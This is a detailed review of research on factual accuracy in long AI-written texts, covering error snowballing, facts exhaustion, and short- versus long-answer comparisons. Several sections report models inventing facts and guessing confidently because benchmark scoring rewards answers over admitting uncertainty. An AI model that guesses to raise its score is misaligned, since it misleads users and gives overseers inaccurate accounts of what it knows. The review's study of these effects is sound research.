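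Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed the errors on senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But Zhang and colleagues designed the experiment to produce snowballing. They chose questions they expected a model to be unable to answer in one step, and only a false reason can support a wrong answer to such a question. Facts in a biography are less closely connected, since a wrong birth year doesn't require a wrong employer. Zhang and colleagues offered snowballing in open-ended text only as a hypothesis.

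In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors cause more errors by planting wrong answers among a model's earlier ones. They gave models a list that assigned a number to each word, then presented words one at a time and asked for a running total. Before the hundredth word, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong. A model got credit if it added the latest number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models handled long error-free histories better, but planted errors also reduced their accuracy.

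These results are strong evidence that a model's own mistakes can lead to others. But they come from arithmetic in which the prompt supplied every number, so they don't show how large the effect is when a model recalls facts. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on long repetitive tasks also fell faster than it would if errors were independent. However, the fitted factor for how errors build up was only 1.003 to 1.10, where 1 means independence.

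*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) also found little support for this view in ordinary prose. It examined whether sentences in model responses stayed faithful to a source, and an unfaithful sentence was a poor predictor of unfaithfulness in each of the next four sentences. One reason may be that a model with a source can return to it after an error, while a model writing from memory has only its own text and weights.

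### Accuracy from the beginning to the end of a response

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of snowballing in factual writing from memory. It covers 11 models with downloadable weights: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three Llama models and two OLMo models. The models wrote about 64 people from FActScore, 401 varied topics from LongFact++, and 48 subjects from WildHallucinations, which draws on real conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's Claude extracted and judged the claims, using web search for the first two sets and a fixed collection of web pages for the third. Chakrabarti left out claims on which Claude reached no decision, so the error rates are not directly comparable with LLMpedia's.

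Chakrabarti then fitted a logistic regression that estimates the chance of an unsupported claim at each point in a response, while allowing some responses to have more errors overall. The rise in this chance from beginning to end was statistically clear in 20 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark on FActScore and LongFact++, and for 10 of the 11 models on WildHallucinations. Half of the WildHallucinations subjects have a Wikipedia page, and accuracy declined on those too, so obscure subjects can't fully explain the decline.

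The table gives the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++. The last two columns are approximate, calculated by multiplying the starting error rate by the relative rise.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Rise in percentage points | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 9 | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 19 | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 23 | 49% |
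| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20 | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15 | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17 | 28% |

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable because their mistakes snowball faster. The relative rise in error rate over a response does grow with model size, from 14% to 153%, but mostly because larger models start with fewer errors. An increase of 17 percentage points more than doubles an error rate of 11% but would raise one of 63% by only about a quarter. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4-billion-parameter model and does not increase steadily with size. The 32-billion-parameter model was also the most accurate of the six at both the beginning and the end of its responses.

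The largest possible relative rise also depends on the starting rate. A rate of 63% can rise by at most 59%, at which point every claim is unsupported, whereas a rate of 11% could rise by 800%. The regression coefficient, which measures the change in log-odds, is less affected by this problem. It increases from 0.40 to 1.00 over the three smallest models, then changes little, with values of 0.98, 0.81 and 1.14 for the three largest.

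The results on the other two benchmarks fit Chakrabarti's conclusion somewhat better. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the same multiplication gives rises of about 2, 5, 26, 27, 20 and 32 points on FActScore, and 3, 22, 24, 37, 17 and 40 on WildHallucinations. The largest model has the biggest rise on both. On WildHallucinations it finished with about 85% of its claims unsupported, compared with 70% for the 14-billion model. These estimates are much less certain than those for LongFact++ because they use far fewer subjects, and the 14-billion model is an exception to the upward trend on both benchmarks. The 0.6-billion model's rises are very small partly because it started with 97% and 89% of its claims unsupported, which left little room for an increase.

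Accuracy could decline over the course of a response for reasons other than snowballing. A model might state its best-known facts first, the explanation Zhao and colleagues favor for the decline in their own tests. Chakrabarti therefore also examined whether errors tend to follow other errors.

### Errors that follow errors

For the four smallest Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti compared claims right after an unsupported claim with claims right after a supported one. A hard subject will produce many errors even if none causes another, so the main comparison uses only responses that contain both supported and unsupported claims.

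| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The relative risk is the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim divided by the rate after a supported one. It was above 1 for every model, and higher, from 1.28 to 2.85, when Chakrabarti included all responses. It also increased with model size, but the difference between the two rates in percentage points was nearly the same for the three larger models. As with the decline over a response, the ratio grows mainly because the rate after a supported claim gets smaller.

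Using only mixed responses, which contain both correct and incorrect claims, removes only part of the effect of hard subjects. For example, two long responses with equal numbers of claims could have error rates of 20% and 80%, with all errors independent. Both would almost certainly be mixed. Their combined error rate would be 68% after an error and 32% after a correct claim, a relative risk of 2.1 even though no error led to another. The restriction can also bias the result downward, because it excludes responses with only errors, which strong snowballing would sometimes produce.

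The judge, Claude, could also create runs of errors. It assessed all the claims in a response, and finding one unsupported claim may have made it more likely to label the next one unsupported. Chakrabarti had no human check of the verdicts and instead used a signal based on the models' word probabilities, which was computed without Claude's labels. The signal agreed with those labels only moderately, scoring 0.68 to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

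Even if the whole difference were causal, its effect would soon level off if each claim affected only the next one. At the 8-billion-parameter model's rates, the chance of an unsupported claim would rise from 29% just after a supported claim to about 37% within three or four claims, then stay there. But Chakrabarti found that errors in the FActScore biographies increased at a roughly constant rate throughout. Either errors affect much later claims, or something else contributes to the decline.

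### Steering the model away from errors

Chakrabarti also tried to reduce snowballing by changing how a model chooses its words. A stronger model from the same family ran alongside the one that was writing. For each possible next token x, the two models' disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the probability from the writing model and p_O the probability from the stronger one. The average of the squared disagreement has two parts: the square of the average disagreement and the variance, which measures how much the disagreement differs from token to token. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". A model can agree fairly well with the stronger one on average and still sometimes pick a word to which the stronger one gives almost no probability. That word then stays in the text, and everything after it has to follow from it.

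Both the variance and the writing model's own uncertainty jump at the start of the first unsupported claim. The uncertainty falls by half within one token, while the variance takes three to five tokens to do so. This may make later errors harder to detect. A common detection method, which compares several answers from the same model, gave a signal about 30% weaker for errors that followed another error than for the first in a run. But three to five tokens is only a few words, and the responses in the steering experiment contained roughly one claim every 30 tokens, so most of the extra variance would disappear before the next claim was complete.

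In the steering experiment, a program detected places where the writing model gave unusually little probability to the stronger model's preferred token. It kept the average disagreement the same but reduced its variance over the next few tokens, then let the model continue. The best settings halved the variance and removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the response across six models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the unsupported share fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The responses stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Increasing the variance brought little or no improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so disturbing the text was not enough by itself.

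Chakrabarti acknowledges that these figures are an upper limit. The method requires a stronger model at every step, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The Qwen3 and OLMo tests used only about 20 responses per model. More importantly, the program intervened at 16 to 48 tokens in each response. It could have prevented many errors individually, by making words less likely when the stronger model gave them a low probability, rather than by stopping one error from leading to the next.

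A second experiment addressed this by intervening only in the gap between an unsupported claim and the next claim. Chakrabarti selected pairs of consecutive unsupported claims, reran the text from the gap with reduced variance, and found that 21% to 60% of the second errors disappeared. Some would probably have disappeared in any rerun, because changing even one word can lead to a different next claim. In the ordinary mixed responses of the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, 32% to 50% of the claims after an unsupported one were supported. The intervention removed 21% to 52% of second errors in these models, which is not clearly better. A fairer comparison would have rerun the text from the same point without reducing the variance.

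All of Chakrabarti's models wrote with thinking mode off, so they didn't reason before responding. When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on in Qwen3, the same model family, planted errors no longer reduced accuracy, even when every earlier total was wrong. Thinking may help less with articles. In the running-total task, the model reasoned again before each new answer and never referred back to the earlier totals in its reasoning. A model that reasons once and then writes a whole article still has to continue from any mistake it makes while writing.

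## The view that models run out of reliable facts and start guessing

A text can become less accurate as it goes on even if no error causes another. A model writing a biography may begin with the facts it has learned best, such as the person's nationality and occupation, and a few paragraphs later have only less certain details left. Zhao and colleagues call this facts exhaustion and argue that it is the main reason longer answers contain a larger share of errors. A short-answer benchmark would not detect it, because each question asks for one fact and the model never has to find more to write.

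### Longer answers from the same model

Zhao and colleagues first measured the effect of length. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people from FActScore, changing only the requested length, which was about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They did the same for 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus. Wikipedia or a web search supported 94.5% of all the claims in the biographies at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, the figure fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

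These averages include the accurate opening, so they understate how much worse the added text is. If a longer biography repeats the content of the 100-word one with the same accuracy, and the number of claims grows in proportion to its length, the second hundred words must be about 90% accurate to bring the average down to 92.2%, and the last 300 words about 89%. Almost all of the decline happens right after the opening. The unaltered biographies in Zhao and colleagues' tests of error propagation show a similar pattern, with 97% of claims supported in the first sentence and 91% in the rest.

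If a model were steadily running out of reliable facts, its accuracy should fall with each hundred words. The results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that a few basic facts about a person are easy to get right and the rest are about equally hard.

The decline is also small compared with the gap between MMLU and LLMpedia, which is more than 21 points. If every further word were about 89% accurate, a biography of 716 words, the target length for LLMpedia's articles, would still be about 90% accurate overall. Length alone therefore can't explain most of the gap. Length could matter much more for a village or a minor official about whom the model has learned two or three facts, since the model would run out of facts in the first paragraph. GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia pages were longer than its other articles and still had a much higher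 true rate, so accuracy probably depends on the length of a text relative to how much the model knows about its subject.

### Testing what changes with length

In a longer answer, each new claim follows more text, and the model has to find more to write about the same subject. Zhao and colleagues tested these two differences separately.

To test the effect of the preceding text, they asked for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life in about 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career in 200 words and was the only part they checked. After 100 words on early life, 92.50% of the career claims were supported, and after about 400 words, 92.26%. When the first part was about personal life, the figure rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%. A few hundred words of earlier text evidently made little difference to accuracy, although this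 doesn't rule out an effect in texts of several thousand words.

To test the effect of exhausting a topic, researchers compared two ways of having GPT-4o write about a person. In the first, it wrote 400 words about the person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words about their career. In the second, it wrote 200 words on each topic in a single answer, then did so again with the topics in reverse order. Both versions produced about 400 words per topic, but the second never required more than 200 at a time. The second version had 88.27% of its claims supported, compared with 86.02% for the first. For early life and personal life, the figures were 85.35% and 82.49%. Across all the pairs of topics, the share of supported claims was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher for the shorter passages.

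This is the best evidence for facts exhaustion, because the topics and the total length were the same in both versions. The first half of each 400-word passage should be as accurate as a 200-word passage, so the drop in the second half is larger than the overall difference. On that assumption, accuracy fell from 88% in the first 200 words to about 84% in the second 200 for early life and career, and from 85% to about 80% for early life and personal life.

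The choice of topic seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount of text. When GPT-4o could choose what to put in a biography, 90.5% of its claims were supported, even at 500 words. When it had to write 400 words each on early life and personal life, only 82.5% were. This is further evidence for the view that models start guessing when they run out of reliable facts. A model that is free to choose will mostly write about what it knows, and it becomes less accurate when the request takes that choice away.

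Some of the unsupported claims, however, were padding rather than wrong facts. A 400-word passage on the early life of Doug Sheehan, an American actor, describes Southern California as vibrant and culturally rich and says he was exposed to the entertainment industry from a young age. Zhao and colleagues' checker counts any claim it finds no support for as an error, so padding lowers the score as much as a false date does.

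One of Zhao and colleagues' own examples doesn't fit the explanation very well either. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. They present this as an incorrect detail that the model added when it needed more material. But the model's 100-word biography includes the same appointment and dates it to February 2010. In the longer text, the model gave a different date for a fact it had included in the shorter one, rather than adding a more obscure fact after running out of others.

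### One model, and no direct measure of its knowledge

These results all come from one model, now more than two years old. Zhao and colleagues chose it partly because it keeps to a requested length, and they warn that the design may not work on models that follow length instructions less closely. Other researchers do not appear to have repeated the topic test on newer models.

The closest later evidence is *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), which tested several models with prompts that requested a series of specific facts. Accuracy fell steadily for facts requested later in the prompt. The prompt set the order, so the models could not put their best-known facts first. Facts exhaustion would therefore explain the decline only if the later facts happened to be harder.

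The other weakness is that Zhao and colleagues could not observe what GPT-4o knew. They inferred from the drop in accuracy that it had run out of reliable facts, but that drop is what they were trying to explain. A more direct test would turn each claim from a long answer into a separate question and ask it several times. If the model had run out of reliable facts, it should do badly on the later claims even when it is asked about each one separately.

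### Why pretraining leads to guesses

A model that runs out of facts could stop writing instead of making errors. GPT-4o in these experiments and GPT-5-mini in LLMpedia kept going partly because they had instructions to write a certain number of words. But models also invent facts when nobody asks for a particular length. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's researchers, gave three different wrong dates.

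Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a two-part explanation, which they first released as a preprint in 2025. The first part concerns pretraining, the initial stage of training on next-word prediction. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

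err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false and err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid" test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The ratio between them is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make it small. The result is that a model which can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones, even if its training text contained no errors at all.

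Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to tell right from wrong and seldom makes mistakes in them. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

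A model may still be able to learn a fact from a single mention. The number of facts that appear only once is used to estimate how many are missing altogether, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a large sample of text mentions many people's birthdays only once, it probably omits many others, and the model can only guess those. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because the training text mentions nearly all of them many times.

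The 20% figure is a simplification, because the full theorem subtracts δ and two other terms, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate for these birthdays is about 18% with 100 million examples but only 8% with one million.

The theorem also doesn't explain some well-known errors. Published books and articles usually appear in many places, including catalogs, reference lists and their authors' web pages, so few of them should be one-off facts. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

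The birthday result covers single facts with one correct answer, so applying it to encyclopedia articles is an extrapolation. But this extrapolation fits what Zhao and colleagues found. The opening of a biography mostly repeats facts that many documents contain, while a detailed account of someone's childhood may depend on one document or none. The extrapolation also gives a reason to expect models to invent more about obscure subjects, which make up most of LLMpedia.

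### Why later training may not remove the guesses

A model can avoid these errors by answering that it doesn't know, and developers train models further after pretraining partly to encourage this. In the second part of their explanation, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages such answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from guessing is p, which is better than the zero it gets for declining. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

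With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, the expected score from guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × L,

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows how this changes the best choice for a model that is 30% or 80% sure of its answer. Declining always scores zero.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if more than this sure | Expected score when 30% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
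|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. MMLU has no "I don't know" option.

This scoring can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and the older o4-mini 24%, so o4-mini is slightly better by accuracy. But gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of the questions wrongly and declined 52%, while o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and declined only 1%. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51.

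In a later run, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also tested the effect of explaining the scoring in the prompt. The models received either the questions alone or the questions with a note that only correct answers earned credit, so they should make their best guess.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
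| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini's results are especially useful because it wrote LLMpedia. When it could decline, 43% of its answers were correct. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the question set, but the share of the set it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the additional answers was right. The model can therefore separate, to some extent, the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, but one sentence in the prompt is enough to make it answer many of the latter anyway. LLMpedia's instructions on length and links might have a similar effect, although nobody has tested this directly.

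The same figures suggest how guessing could widen the gap between short-answer and long-text scores, by raising the first and lowering the second. Guessing raised the share of all questions that GPT-5-mini answered correctly from 16% to 22%, and this is the share a benchmark usually reports. But among the questions it attempted, the share it answered correctly fell from 43% to 22%, which is closer to what a claim-by-claim check of an article measures.

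### How far scoring explains the guessing

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from reducing errors. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, and counted a model as declining if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, all four models scored higher after the change.

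The experiment shows that accuracy scores favor guessing, but establishing that these scores are why today's models guess would require evidence about how companies train and select models. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than o4-mini's, so accuracy on that test was not the deciding factor in that release.

Explaining the penalty to the models did not solve the problem either. When the prompt specified scoring equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points, the models declined more often, but without the consistency check all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question. Part of the problem must therefore be that the models judge their own certainty poorly.

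### How often current models guess

Some newer benchmarks do penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. Declining to answer has no effect on the score.

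Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how many of its answers are wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the original version of the benchmark, at 57% according to Artificial Analysis, and the website Live in the Future reports its hallucination rate as 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of the 43% it failed to answer correctly). About 61% of its full answers were right.

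In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a smaller one, version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. On this version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a main score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The table's other figures for these two models are approximate values derived from the definitions.

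| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon gives no full answer to over a third of the questions. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its main score is not among the top three, which means it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines many questions, not only because it answers many correctly.

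When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The leaders now score around 50 on a set without the easiest questions. It is less clear how much of this improvement carries over to long texts, where declining to answer means leaving a claim out. AA-Omniscience does not test whether models do that.

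## Whether the same fact is less safe in a long answer

The three explanations are all meant to explain the gap between MMLU scores above 90% and the 68.4% true rate for GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia. But text length is only one of several differences between these scores.

| | MMLU | LLMpedia's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Picks one of four options | Writes the claim unaided |
| Who picks the subject | People collecting exam questions | The model, through its links |
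| How well known the subject is | Mostly textbook material | Often obscure |
| What counts against the model | A wrong choice | A claim that the evidence contradicts or does not settle |

The last difference is large enough to explain the whole gap. Of the claims in GPT-5-mini's articles that could be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia, about 97% were right.

The two scores may come from different models. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the score above 90% to leading models in general and give no MMLU score for GPT-5-mini. For the benchmark, they cite only the 2020 paper that introduced it, in which no model reached 50%. Some models score above 90% today, but nobody measured the 21-point gap by giving one model both tests.

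### A smaller encyclopedia with the same settings

Saeed and Razniewski's trial runs show how much the score depends on the subjects, for the same model and kind of text. They had GPT-5-mini write 5,000 articles under each of eight settings, then checked 500 from each set against Wikipedia. With the settings they chose for the full encyclopedia, the true rate was 89.5%, almost exactly the benchmark figure, but in the random sample from the full encyclopedia it was 68.4%.

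Part of this drop comes from a change in the check. The trial's results seem to come from an earlier check that more often treated missing evidence as a contradiction, because they are identical in both versions of the paper and their false rate was 4.5%, compared with 1.2% in the full sample. The earlier check gave the main encyclopedia, then about 741,000 articles, a true rate of 74.7%. The better comparison is therefore between 89.5% and 74.7%, a drop of about 15 points.

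The trial articles were probably much closer to the starting subject, Vannevar Bush. Saeed and Razniewski do not report how many hops away they were, but GPT-5-mini's main crawl had only 2,403 subjects within two hops and 40,923 more at three, so its first 5,000 articles would be split about evenly between these two groups. In the earlier check, the true rate was 88.2% at hop 2 and 84.2% at hop 3, so an even mixture should score about 86%, fairly close to the trial's 89.5%. The instructions on length were the same in both runs, so they can't explain why the larger encyclopedia did worse.

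### The same facts asked alone and together

A direct test must ask a model for the same fact in a short answer and a long one. Saad Obaid ul Islam, Anne Lauscher and Goran Glavaš did this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, with a test called SLAQ. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions about each article, 3,000 in all, and one long question asking for the same five facts. For example, the long question about the Punic Wars asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with. The researchers checked all the questions by hand and found faults in about 2%.

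Sixteen downloadable models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters each, answered both versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with the reference answer. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either format, and all but the two smallest models did better on the short questions. Between 73% and 78% of the facts received the same verdict in both formats.

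Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because a model that is usually wrong will often be wrong in both formats. If a model got 40% of the facts right in each format and the two results were unrelated, 52% of the facts would still be either right in both or wrong in both (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Where the results differ, some facts are right only when asked about alone, and others only in the long answer. The invented model below gets 45% of facts right alone and 40% right in long answers, with 75% agreement.

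| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked alone | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong when asked alone | 10% | 45% |

In long answers, this model loses a third of the facts that it gets right alone (15 of 45), but it also gets 10% of all the facts right only in the long answer, so the net loss is five points. Some of the disagreement between short and long answers may come from wording, since rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the length stays the same. Asking each short question twice in different words would show how much.

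The judge's mistakes add to the disagreement. In a test on 500 facts, Gemini, the judge, agreed with a human on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If Gemini was wrong whenever it disagreed with the human, and its errors on short and long answers were independent, it would have given different verdicts on about 12% of the facts whose two answers should have received the same one. The observed disagreement was 22% to 27%, so a substantial part of it could come from the judge.

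Ul Islam and colleagues consider their most important result to be a second score, which subtracts the share of facts that are wrong both ways from the share that are right both ways. It was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51. However, this score contains nothing that the accuracy figures don't. Let a be the share of facts that are right only when asked alone, and F_S and F_L the accuracy of short and long answers. Then F_S − a of the facts are right both ways and 1 − F_L − a are wrong both ways, so the score is always

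(F_S − a) − (1 − F_L − a) = F_S + F_L − 1.

A negative value means that the model's average accuracy across the two formats was below 50%. The best model averaged 49.5% and the worst 24.5%. These models are much weaker than GPT-5-mini, and a larger model might lose more or fewer facts in long answers.

### Whether later facts suffer from their position

Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, about five points per position. Ul Islam and colleagues still report this decline in the abstract of their January 2026 revision. They attribute it to the burden of handling several requests at once.

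The order of the questions could produce the same result. The researchers instructed o3-mini to write five short questions and then a long question that lists them, and they describe no shuffling. If o3-mini worked through each article from the top, its first question would tend to be about the basic facts in the opening and its fifth about a detail. Comparing accuracy on the short questions across the same five positions would help settle this. If that accuracy also fell by about 20 points, the later facts were harder. Shuffling the order in the long question would be an even better test.

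The scoring may also exaggerate the decline. The prompt asked for a clear and concise answer, but any fact that the long answer leaves out counts as wrong. A model that covered three of five facts correctly and then stopped would score zero on the last two without making a false claim. LLMpedia's true rate doesn't penalize omissions, because it covers only claims the model made.

The long question may be easier in at least one respect. It mentions a "renowned Carthaginian general", which reveals one of the powers that fought the Punic Wars, while the short question asking for those powers contains no such hint. The hint would make the benefit of asking for facts separately look smaller than it is.

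### Why right and wrong answers come in streaks

Right and wrong answers in SLAQ tended to come in streaks. Ul Islam and colleagues take this as evidence of snowballing, but if some subjects are easier than others, streaks will appear even when no answer affects another.

Half the subjects came from popular pages and half from obscure ones. Suppose a model gets 58% of the facts right on popular subjects and 20% on obscure ones, and getting one fact right doesn't affect the next. A run of correct answers about a subject still suggests that the subject is popular, so the next answer is more likely to be correct too.

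| Earlier answers | Next answer correct in SLAQ | Next answer correct in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Last four right | 57% | 57% |
| Last one right | 45% | 48% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | 25% |

The invented case comes within three points of every SLAQ figure without any snowballing, but it ignores the decline by position. A streak of four right answers can only come before the fifth fact, which models got right 30% of the time on average, so the rise to 57% is larger in SLAQ than in the example. Finer differences in difficulty between subjects, or combining results from models of unequal ability, could explain the extra rise. Snowballing could also contribute, but streaks alone can't show that it does.

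SLAQ's paired questions allow a better test. Researchers could take only the facts that a model got right when asked about each one alone, then compare how often it got them wrong in the long response after a right answer and after a wrong one. This would remove much of the effect of question difficulty.

Ul Islam and colleagues also switched off components of four small Qwen models, one at a time, and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the correct word. This showed which components each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both the short and the long answer, the two answers shared 31.6% of all the components used in either, compared with 27.2% when it got only one right. A simple classifier using six measures of this kind could tell these two cases apart about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

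This might mean that the model retrieves facts differently in long answers, but it might also be because one of the two answers in the second group was wrong. The model was therefore usually producing different words, which may depend on different components at any length. Comparing a right and a wrong short answer to reworded versions of the same question would show whether length matters.

### Facts that a model has learned but cannot recall

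A model can get a fact right when asked about it alone and wrong in a long answer only if it can fail to produce a fact it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that this happens often, even with short questions. Its WikiProfile benchmark of 2,150 facts separates those a model never learned from those it learned but cannot recall. The results come from 4 million responses by 13 models, or roughly 140 per model for each fact.

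GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had learned 95% to 98% of the facts, so most of their errors on this benchmark were failures of recall. These failures were more common for obscure facts and for questions that reverse the usual direction, such as asking who a woman's child is instead of who a person's mother is. When a model could think before answering, it recalled up to 65% of the facts it had otherwise failed to recall.

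A model that seems to run out of facts may therefore be failing to recall facts it knows. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, GPT-4o may have known more about a person's early life than it recalled. If so, better prompting could make long texts more accurate without further training. However, WikiProfile tests models with questions, so it doesn't show that recall gets harder in a long text. Its figure of 95% to 98% also applies to the facts in the benchmark and may be much too high for the minor places and people in LLMpedia's outer hops.

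In trial runs, Saeed and Razniewski tested two ways of helping GPT-5-mini before it wrote an article. In some runs, the model first listed facts about the subject with a confidence score for each, and the program flagged facts that scored below 0.75. In others, the model could do more reasoning. The table gives the true rates with the ordinary writing prompt.

| | Minimal reasoning | Somewhat more reasoning |
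|---|---|---|
| No list of facts | 89.5% | 84.6% |
| List of facts first | 93.0% | 89.3% |

Listing facts first raised the true rate by 3.5 to 4.7 points, perhaps because it helped the model recall facts it had learned or avoid ones it hadn't. More reasoning lowered the true rate, which is surprising given the WikiProfile result. When the model didn't list facts first, more reasoning also raised the false rate from 4.5% to 8.2%. Saeed and Razniewski suggest that longer reasoning adds speculative detail. Both results could be right, because a question gives the model one fact to search for, while an article lets it add whatever its reasoning turns up. The comparison is imperfect because the model wrote a separate set of 5,000 articles in each setting, and the subjects may have differed.

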